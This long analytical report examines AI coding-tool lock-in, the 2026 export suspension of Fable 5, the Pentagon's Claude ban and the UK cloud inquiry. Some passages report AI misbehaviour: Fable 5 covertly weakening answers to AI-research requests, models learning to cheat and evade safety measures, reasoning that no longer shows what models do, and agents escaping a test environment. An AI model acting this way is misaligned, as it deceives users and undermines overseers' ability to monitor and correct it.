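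Anthropic later tested that claim. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result. If the result is correct, the order did little to keep this ability from attackers, since the Chinese Kimi models are usually open-weight. But officials also had to consider whether a similar trick could unlock the much stronger abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the American and British governments and others had spent thousands of hours trying to bypass the model's safeguards, and that none had found a method that worked so broadly.

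Anthropic made several concessions before Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models, report serious bypasses quickly and set aside computing power for government research. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the company's security commitments when he lifted the controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

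### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce gave its order in an "is informed" letter, which its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can use to tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The bureau had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P Global (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letters do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

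Commerce relied on two provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for using the second, but calls a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world unprecedented.

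The larger doubt, set out in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. Export rules cover the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner, even in the United States. A Fable 5 user receives answers but never sees the model's weights or code. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and three of its earlier opinions had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought Commerce did not already have that power.

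Commerce could argue that access to the model amounts to slowly releasing it, because a foreign company could copy it through distillation. But the rules exempt compiled programs from the ban on release to foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce has a better argument about the model's answers, since working attack code might count as controlled technology. That argument would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it could justify banning the whole model only if Anthropic's filters were failing.

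Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. An order this short can harm customers before a court rules, so they have little practical protection even if the order's legal basis is weak.

### What customers lost

Most customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. Fable 5 had been public for three days, too little time for a company to approve it, tune prompts for it or train staff to use it. Opus 4.8, which was half the price, was still available, as were OpenAI's and Google's models. The team of 100 developers in the earlier examples would have lost little more than the upgrade to Fable 5.

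The order would have cost the team far more if it had covered every Claude model. With no approved substitute, the team would have lost about $17,000 of work a day, the rate in the earlier example, or roughly $300,000 over the 18 days. Anthropic's account of the suspension includes no figures for how much work moved to Opus 4.8, went to rivals or stopped. Those figures would have shown how quickly customers can replace a new model, but little about lock-in, because nobody had had time to become locked in to it.

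Mythos 5's partners probably lost more. They were using it to find security flaws, and Anthropic says no other model is as good at this. Government-approved American organisations regained access after two weeks, but on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating over the international partners. Access for this small group depended on nationality and Washington's approval much more directly than it did for ordinary programmers.

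### The security case for the order

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the case for acting quickly. If officials believe a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards. A mistaken suspension leaves customers with an older model for a few weeks, while a delay could let attackers collect working exploits that nobody can take back. On this view, the order succeeded because Anthropic fixed the weakness within weeks, gave the government earlier access to future models and kept its business.

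CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the order backfired. It points out that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and that Commerce stopped it within a day of a company's complaint. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over a separate dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindication of his break with Anthropic, which made it harder to believe that officials had looked only at the technical evidence. Kessler told Congress that the government had assessed the risk independently, but it has not published that assessment.

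The concessions are good evidence that the government had leverage over Anthropic, since an open-ended ban on its best product would have hurt the company much more than it hurt the government. But they reveal little about leverage over foreign countries, because Commerce asked nothing of the foreign customers who lost access, and those customers had nothing to offer that would have restored it.

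The order also hurt American companies as much as foreign ones. A long ban would have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry, and Rozenshtein gives this as a reason the government wanted a quick settlement. But if Anthropic develops a way to verify its users' nationality, Commerce could cut off one country without cutting off American customers. Carrying out such a threat would do less harm to the United States, so other governments would have more reason to believe it.

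### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

The government also influenced OpenAI's next release, without a formal order. On June 26, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* explains that it did so at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. OpenAI complied but objected that the process "keeps the best tools from users", including companies that defend against cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). It scheduled the public release for July 9 (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

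Nobody lost access to a model they already used, and a 13-day delay would hardly affect most software teams. The delay could matter more to companies that compete with the chosen partners, because the partners got the new model first.

An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not take part. The Fable 5 order had made that threat credible.

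The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it, so foreign customers cannot tell which models the government might hold back, or for how long.

### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic arose from a $200 million contract they signed in July 2025. The contract barred the department from letting Claude control lethal weapons or using it for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to make its AI contracts allow "any lawful use," and on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused.

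President Trump then told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from the court's opinion. The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The department was determined to leave its provider and could order its staff to do so, yet it still allowed itself up to six months.

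The ban affected other companies through their contracts. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported in April that defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. A contractor with both military and civilian customers therefore had to use a second coding tool for its Pentagon work or stop using Claude altogether.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws, and the rulings conflict. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, and the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample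 support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, criticises the ruling for widening the definition of supply-chain risk and leaving contractors unsure which products they may use. A contractor now has to consider whether its provider might get into a dispute with the government, as well as whether the provider's software is secure.

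The ban failed, at least at first, to make Anthropic accept the contract terms the department wanted. Anthropic gave up the business instead, which it could afford to do because the contract was worth far less than Claude Code alone was earning. It obeyed the June order within hours, however, because breaking export-control law is a crime. The government has much more power over an American provider as its regulator than as its customer.

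### What other governments did

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that governments and companies everywhere learned from the June order that relying on American AI is a risk. It points to a rush of alternatives. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a licence that lets anyone download and run it. The city of Rio de Janeiro followed on June 14 with an open model that it had adapted from Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised a model "without the risk of export controls".

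These releases are weaker evidence of a reaction to the order than they seem. Training a leading model takes time, so Rio's project almost certainly began before the order, which can have affected only its timing and advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but both projects had already turned to Qwen in 2025. The shift to Chinese models on OpenRouter was also well under way before June and owes much to their low prices.

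European governments had also begun to reduce their dependence on American software before the order, though mainly for office work. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off the court, but the court still decided to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a German open-source package. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 government mailboxes off Microsoft's software that year. In January 2026 France announced that its civil servants would switch from Teams and Zoom to a French video service by 2027.

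Europe has done less about coding models. The French armed forces ministry signed an agreement with Mistral, and Swiss public universities released an open model, Apertus, in September 2025. Neither gives a software team a full substitute for the best American models. Britain has an unusual kind of influence because its AI Security Institute tests American models before release. But in June, Commerce cut off British customers' access without giving Britain any say, even though the institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

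The order shows that access to the newest American models is conditional, and that a foreign customer can lose it on a Friday evening without having done anything wrong. It does not show that foreign software work now depends on one government's consent, since foreign programmers kept working in June because Commerce had left older models alone. However, Commerce could have used the same legal argument against those models too, and Mayer Brown warns that the precedent could reach far beyond one or two developers' models.

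Countries that turn to open-weight models remove that risk, but most would still rely on Chinese companies for new versions. They would also need chips to run the models, and the leading supplier is Nvidia, an American company whose exports the same bureau already controls.

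## Pressure on safety decisions

The US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, but providers make most safety decisions themselves. They decide when a model is ready for release, which uses to block and whether to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Customers' reliance on AI coding tools could push providers to take more risks, but it could also let them take fewer, because a provider would not lose locked-in customers by being careful.

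### How reliance could make providers less careful

The argument is that withdrawing or restricting a model harms customers who rely on it, and the provider then loses revenue and faces complaints and lobbying. The provider would therefore release models early, restrict them lightly and withdraw them late.

Customers' losses depend on how much the provider withdraws. In the earlier example, losing access to every model overnight cost a team of 100 developers $620,000. But a provider that finds a danger in its newest model can usually withdraw that model alone, and customers then lose little more than the upgrade, as in the June suspension. They would lose more if they had already rewritten their prompts and tests for the new model, or if the danger affected every model the provider sells.

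A provider's loss from withdrawing a model depends on where its customers go. Suppose the team uses Fable 5 and Anthropic withdraws it. If the team moves to a rival, Anthropic loses the $10,000 a month in profit it made from the team. If the team does the same work with Opus 4.8, which costs half as much, Anthropic loses $5,000 a month, assuming the same profit margin. A provider with captive customers therefore loses less by withdrawing a model, because those customers switch to its other models instead of a rival's.

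Customers do resist model withdrawals. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after many complained. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the Fable 5 order is another example. But danger was not OpenAI's reason for removing GPT-4o, and most complaints were about conversation, not coding. Neither case involved a provider that kept selling a model it believed to be dangerous.

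Withdrawing a dangerous model can be expensive, but leaving it in use can cost the provider more, through lawsuits, a government ban or the loss of customers whose own systems the model has damaged. The argument that cost discourages withdrawal is strongest when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. If a criminal uses a coding agent to break into a hospital, the hospital may have no contract with the provider and no easy way to make it pay, whereas every customer who loses the agent can complain or leave.

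### Customers who cannot leave

Suppose a provider adds a safety filter that also blocks some harmless requests, and the nuisance costs each developer the equivalent of $60 a month. A rival charges the same price and has no such filter. A team of 100 developers that can move for free will leave. If moving costs the team $120,000, or $100 per developer per month over a year, it will stay and the provider can keep its filter.

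Suppose the provider cuts back on testing, and a more careful rival's service would be worth $60 a month more to each developer. By the same arithmetic, a team that can switch for free leaves, while one that would have to pay $120,000 to switch stays despite the worse testing.

| | Customers want fewer restrictions than the provider imposes | Customers want more safety than the provider offers |
|---|---|---|
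| Moving is free | They leave for a less restricted rival, so the provider has a reason to loosen its rules | They leave for a more careful rival, so the provider has a reason to improve |
| Moving costs $120,000 | They stay, and the provider can keep its restrictions | They stay, and the provider can keep saving money on safety |

Lock-in weakens customers' ability to push a provider toward either stricter or looser safety measures, so its effect on safety depends on what the provider would do without that pressure. With locked-in customers, a provider can be stricter if its leaders worry about misuse more than the customers do, or more careless if it wants to save money.

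Either provider has a limited amount of this freedom. If it charges the team $300 per developer per month when a rival charges $200, the $100 difference already equals the team's switching cost, so any new nuisance will make the team leave unless the provider lowers its price.

Customers are also more likely to press for some kinds of safety than others. A bank wants secure code and protection for its data, and it may change providers to get them. It has much less reason to pay for a filter that stops other people from misusing the same model, especially if the filter interrupts its own programmers. Easy switching should therefore do more to improve the quality of generated code than to prevent cyberattacks.

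The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that customers who cannot leave have more reason to complain, but that complaints carry more weight from customers who can leave.

### The race to sign up customers

Lock-in has a different effect when customers have not yet chosen a provider, and can make it more expensive to delay a model for safety. Suppose a provider delays its next model by a month for more safety tests, while a rival releases a better model than any now on sale. During that month, 100 new teams choose a tool, and all of them choose the rival's. The delayed model then comes out and is better than the rival's. If switching is free, the 100 teams move to it, and the delay has cost the provider one month's profit from each team, or $1 million at $10,000 per team per month. If switching costs keep the teams with the rival for two years, the delay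 has cost $24 million.

Lock-in has the opposite effect with existing customers. If the provider already has 1,000 teams and they can switch for free, they all use the rival for the month, and the provider loses another $10 million. Lock-in prevents that loss by keeping them from leaving.

| New teams that choose a tool during the delay | Cost of the delay if moving is free | Cost of the delay if teams are locked in for two years |
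|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10.2 million | $4.8 million |
| 44 | $10.4 million | $10.6 million |
| 100 | $11 million | $24 million |

In this example, lock-in makes caution more expensive when new teams each month exceed about 4% of existing teams. Business spending on Claude Code and Codex rose about 24-fold in the year to September 2026, an average of 30% a month. Much of that growth came from existing customers using more, but if even a sixth came from new customers, the market was above the threshold.

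The result depends on how long lock-in lasts. If teams stay with their first choice for six months instead of two years, the threshold rises from 4% to 20%, and it is no longer clear that the market exceeds it. Competition for new customers therefore creates the most pressure to move fast where customers stay longest, as large companies with security reviews and annual contracts tend to do. That pressure should ease as fewer companies are left to sign up.

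### A formal model of lock-in and safety effort

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models how lock-in affects a provider's spending on safety. The provider first chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much effort it makes to reduce harm. The customer sees both choices, adopts the system if it meets a fixed minimum for auditability, and then decides how closely to monitor it. A regulator can penalise the provider for harm only if there is evidence, which is more likely when the system is easy to audit and the customer monitors it closely.

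Monitoring benefits the customer because the evidence lets it recover part of its loss. In the model, the share it can recover is δ/(1 + s), where s is the switching cost and δ is the share it could recover if switching were free. A switching cost of 9 cuts the recoverable share to δ/10. The customer then monitors less and collects less evidence, so the provider expects smaller penalties and makes less effort to prevent harm.

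The provider still meets the minimum for auditability because it must to make the sale. It never exceeds the minimum, since that would cost money and produce more evidence against it. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance", in which the paperwork is in order but the provider makes less effort than would be best for society.

In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the provider makes no effort, and each 0.1 of effort lowers it by 0.1. The other values are round numbers chosen for illustration.

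| Setting | Switching cost | Strength of independent audits | Customer's monitoring | Provider's effort | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The same equations give a probability of harm of about 0.21 if switching is free and 0.42 if customers can never leave. Lock-in can therefore double the probability of harm in this example, but removing it still leaves about a third of the original risk. Independent audits reduce harm more than removing lock-in does, because they produce evidence that the provider cannot suppress. Harm disappears once audit strength reaches about 0.42, however high the switching cost is. Burnat and Davidson warn that an auditor who depends on the provider's goodwill would add little.

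The model covers only one of the four combinations in the earlier table, the one in which captive customers want more safety than they get. It assumes that the customer suffers the harm, which fits a team whose agent writes insecure code but not a hospital attacked by a stranger. It has only one provider and one round, so it leaves out the race to sign up customers and the value of a good reputation. It also treats safety as a level of effort and does not cover the decision to delay or withdraw an AI model.

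Burnat and Davidson report no empirical test, but they suggest measuring whether customers monitor more closely after they change providers or after a law makes changing easier. They also caution that sectors with heavy lock-in may be riskier for other reasons, so simply comparing sectors would prove little.

### Fable 5's terms

Anthropic attached new restrictions to Fable 5 when it released the model on June 9, 2026, and then loosened several of them. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company began keeping every prompt and answer for 30 days, including those sent through Claude Code or a cloud reseller. This applied even to organisations with arrangements under which Anthropic had kept none of their data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations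 of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through.

The rule put some business customers off, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic replaced the rule about twelve weeks later, when it released Fable 5.1. Under the new system, customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software can still check it for misuse. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes the company as responding to customers' feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards". Wells Fargo's security chief said the bank had helped to shape the system, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

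Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. For those customers, Anthropic temporarily gave up the checks that it had said required stored data. This is good evidence that customers can get a provider to loosen a safety measure.

This is weak evidence that their dependence was the cause. The rule didn't apply to older models, so a bank could refuse Fable 5 and keep using Opus 4.8 under its existing terms. It could also switch to OpenAI, which had introduced a similar customer-held arrangement a month earlier. Anthropic was trying to win over customers who could refuse, as in the "moving is free" row of the earlier table, whereas a customer with no alternative would have had to accept the 30 days. The Information has also reported that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen restricted their use of Anthropic over data fears, though not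 necessarily because of this rule.

Anthropic partly reversed another restriction within about a day. It had disclosed in the system card, a 319-page safety document published with the model, that Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker answers to requests about building advanced AI without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry from researchers and developers, the company apologised and said it would make the limits visible. It did not remove them, but visible limits are probably easier to evade because users can learn what triggers them.

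Reliance on Fable 5 in particular cannot explain the reversal, because nobody could have come to depend on the model in a day. The complaints were partly about competition. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. OpenAI gave a safety reason for leaving Cursor, which raised the same suspicion.

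Competition also loosened Fable 5's usage limits. Anthropic had planned to remove the model from its subscriptions but kept postponing the date. In July it extended access by another week and kept Claude Code's weekly limits 50% higher. Willison (2026) attributes the extension to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar ability. Anthropic had originally blamed the limits on a shortage of computing power, so loosening them was a decision about price and supply and had little bearing on safety.

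### Models held back from customers

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company limited Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, as it had Mythos 5. It gave up sales to customers who would have paid for the abilities that Fable's safeguards block. This suggests that commercial pressure does not always override safety concerns. But withholding a model is easier than withdrawing one that customers have already built their work around.

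In April, Anthropic considered models with that level of ability too dangerous for general release, but in June it released one, Fable 5, to everyone. Goldman notes that the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The timing is consistent with commercial pressure, but Anthropic said its new safeguards made the release safe enough. A company about to sell shares also has a strong reason to avoid a public accident. There is no direct evidence that programmers' reliance on Claude Code affected the release date.

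*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. It reports that by November, many employees at the two leading companies no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. One reason is that training that rewards models for passing tests can also teach them to cheat, including by getting around safety measures. Another is that researchers can no longer rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal what it is doing. Some employees thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

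Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Mills's report is good evidence of disagreement inside the companies, but the employees feared commercial pressure in general. Customers cannot depend on a model they have never used, although their demand for better tools may still encourage a provider to release it.

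The providers themselves depend on their models. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and engineering work, by the company's count. If Anthropic decided that a model was too dangerous even for internal use, the decision would slow its own engineers, whether or not any customer complained. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Reliance on coding tools may affect safety most directly in decisions about internal use, but neither company has published an account of a decision in which that reliance was the deciding factor.

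Some of the people Mills describes would keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. This would stop outsiders from using the models freely. It would also make customers more dependent on the companies, because they could no longer connect the best models to the harness they choose.

### Pause and spending commitments

In its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026. Its new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also promises regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which the company describes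 as nonbinding.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. Tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. A company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers.

The company also argues in the policy that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened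 competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's reasons support the claim that competition weakens safety commitments, but they concern rival developers, not customers who would suffer from a pause. Anthropic already had a large coding business to protect by then, but a pause in development would have left that product running. Anthropic would have lost the most business if customers could easily move to a rival's newer model, and less if they were locked in. Lock-in could still have mattered through the race for new customers, though Anthropic does not mention this in its explanations.

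A provider's spending commitments can also make lost revenue more costly. Anthropic, by then a public company, disclosed its future commitments in a securities filing in November 2026. The provider in the earlier example lost only its $10,000 profit when the team left. If it has promised to pay for the computing power even if it goes unused, it loses the team's full $20,000 payment unless it can put the spare capacity to other use. It can do so easily when computing power is scarce, but it may not be able to when demand falls, as it might after a safety withdrawal that affects every customer.

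The commitments therefore give Anthropic a stronger financial reason to keep its products on sale, but the filing does not show that Anthropic released a model early or kept one on sale because of them. The commitments are also not specific to coding tools, since the same computing power runs every product and trains the next models.

### Slowing down together

A provider that delays a release alone risks losing customers to its rivals. If every leading provider delayed by the same month, none would take customers from the others, and most of the $24 million loss in the earlier example would disappear. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI abilities to improve more slowly across the industry so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also argues that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives",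 makes the risks worse.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees about the race but objects to letting the companies police themselves. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the proposal. A slowdown can protect the leader's position as well as the public, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which purpose mattered more.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Each company may slow down by itself, and several may do so at once if they have not agreed to. A claim that the public benefits from less competition is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to accept the claim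 that competition itself was harmful as a justification. Agreements on common safety tests are easier to defend, because companies can still compete to pass them sooner or build better products.

On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs claim that a coordinated slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the agreement largely took shape on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. They also point to a July statement, signed by senior staff at several companies, about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

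The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation. To win, they would have to show that the public statements amounted to an agreement among the companies that harmed customers. Four leaders can endorse the same idea without promising one another anything. Private talks about release dates would be much stronger evidence.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies could begin safety work without waiting for an exemption. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

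Joint slowdowns are legally suspect for good reason. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all held back together, even a team that could switch for free would have few better options, so customers would lose their influence just as they do under lock-in. They could turn to open-weight models, which are a few months behind. A longer slowdown might let their makers catch up, although some of their progress may come from training on the leading models' answers and would then slow too.

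Providers can still act alone on safety. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. A training pause leaves customers with the models they already use, so even those who depend on them have no immediate reason to object. The provider may lose customers later to a rival's next model.

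## What the cloud inquiries found

Of the markets competition officials have studied in depth, cloud computing is the most similar to AI coding tools. Customers rent computing power, storage and databases over the internet and build software that depends on them. A few American companies supply most of the market. Britain began examining it in October 2022 and the European Union in November 2025. Officials in both places found signs that customers are locked in. Some of the causes they identified could also greatly affect coding tools, though others hardly apply.

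### What an inquiry can compel

Most of what outsiders know about switching between coding tools comes from surveys and from records that companies chose to publish. In a market investigation, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can order companies to hand over contracts, accounts and internal documents, and it can fine those that refuse. It can also impose remedies, as its predecessor did in 2009 when it ordered the airport operator BAA to sell Gatwick and Stansted.

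Nobody seems to have published an inquiry of this kind into coding tools. Such an inquiry could establish how many customers leave each provider in a year, what discounts large companies get, and whether Anthropic loses money on heavy Claude Code subscribers. It could also obtain the internal messages preceding the Windsurf and Cursor decisions, which would help separate safety motives from commercial ones.

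Companies' records can still be hard to compare. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, studied the cloud market before the CMA did, and its *Cloud services market study annexes* report that some of the data counted the whole value of a contract on the day of purchase, and some left out discounts from free credits. Ofcom judged that these problems did not change which companies were largest. Revenue from coding tools would be harder to compare, because one subscription often covers both a chatbot and a coding agent, and harness companies pass part of their income on to model providers.

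Officials also have to ask customers why they stay. The CMA's *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* explains that a customer that has never considered switching may not know whether a fee would get in its way, so the CMA could give more weight to customers that had considered it. This is sensible, but those customers may also be unusually unhappy or unusually able to move.

Even with legal powers to obtain records, officials have to infer how the market would have behaved without the barriers. Their inquiries are also slow. According to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, Ofcom opened its study in October 2022 and referred the market to the CMA a year later, and the CMA published its final decision on July 31, 2025. No coding model has recently stayed the usual choice for more than about six months, so an inquiry that long would outlast at least five leading models.

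### What the CMA found

The CMA concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. British customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) divides the services into infrastructure services, which provide raw computing, storage and networking, and platform services, which customers use to build and run applications. It gives market shares as ranges.

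| Provider | Share of infrastructure services, 2024 | Share of platform services, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

These shares cover Britain and the European Economic Area together, and they depend heavily on how the market is defined. Ofcom's *Cloud services market study final report* reported a combined share of 70% to 80% for Amazon and Microsoft in 2022, but that figure covers only Britain and combines infrastructure and platform services.

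Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for several years. Prices were less informative because some had risen and others had fallen.

Fewer than 1% of customers changed cloud provider in a year. Using several clouds at once was more common, but still unusual among small and medium-sized companies, and large companies that did so still spent most of their money with one main provider. The providers' sustained high returns make it less likely that customers stayed simply because they were satisfied, since providers that feared losing customers would probably have cut their prices. However, large scale and good engineering can also produce high returns.

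One barrier was the egress fee, which a cloud company charges for moving data out of its data centres. Suppose the online shop stores 50 terabytes with Amazon. At 9 cents per gigabyte, Amazon's long-standing list price for smaller volumes, moving it all out once would cost about $4,500. If the shop kept its data at Amazon but had a Google service analyse all of it every month, it would pay about $54,000 a year. In 2024, Amazon, Google and Microsoft began to waive the fee, subject to conditions, for customers who left altogether. The CMA still found that egress fees discouraged customers from switching and from using several clouds. The fees most affected smaller customers and those that stored a lot of data relative to their spending.

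Technical differences were another barrier. Each cloud company's services have their own features and interfaces, so a customer may have to rewrite an application to move it. Data also takes time to travel between clouds, and engineers who know one company's products may not know another's.

The CMA cleared two practices that critics had expected it to condemn. Large customers often get a discount for promising to spend a minimum amount, and the CMA found that rivals could profitably compete against these agreements in their current form. It reached a similar view of the free credits that cloud companies give new customers, but warned that credits could become harmful if they grew.

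The CMA found that Microsoft's software licences harmed competition. Many companies run Microsoft products such as Windows Server and the SQL Server database on rented servers. Amazon and Google have to buy those products from Microsoft, and some can cost them more than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. Suppose renting the server costs $300 a month on either cloud, and Microsoft charges its own customers $100 for the database but charges Amazon $110. Amazon would have to charge $410 for both, or cut its server price by $10 to match Microsoft's $400, however efficiently it ran the server. Microsoft also withheld some products from its rivals' clouds and, in most cases, did not let customers use their existing licences there.

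The best-known figure for the harm, £500 million a year, is the CMA's illustration of what customers would overpay if prices were 5% above the competitive level. On that assumption, the £10.5 billion they spent would have been £10 billion in a competitive market. The CMA did not estimate how far prices exceeded the competitive level. If they were 1% above it, the same calculation gives about £100 million.

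Microsoft and Amazon both rejected the findings, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*. Microsoft said the market had never been so dynamic and objected that the recommendations left out Google, which was growing fast. Amazon said the CMA had disregarded clear evidence of strong competition in IT services.

Amazon's argument depends on whether the servers a company can buy for itself count as competition. If they do, Amazon's share is much smaller than 30%, but the CMA measured only public cloud services. An inquiry into coding tools would raise the same question, because a provider could argue that it competes with programmers who write code by hand. Microsoft's objection is weaker as a description of the market in 2024, when Google had at most 10%, than as a forecast.

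### Voluntary changes in Britain

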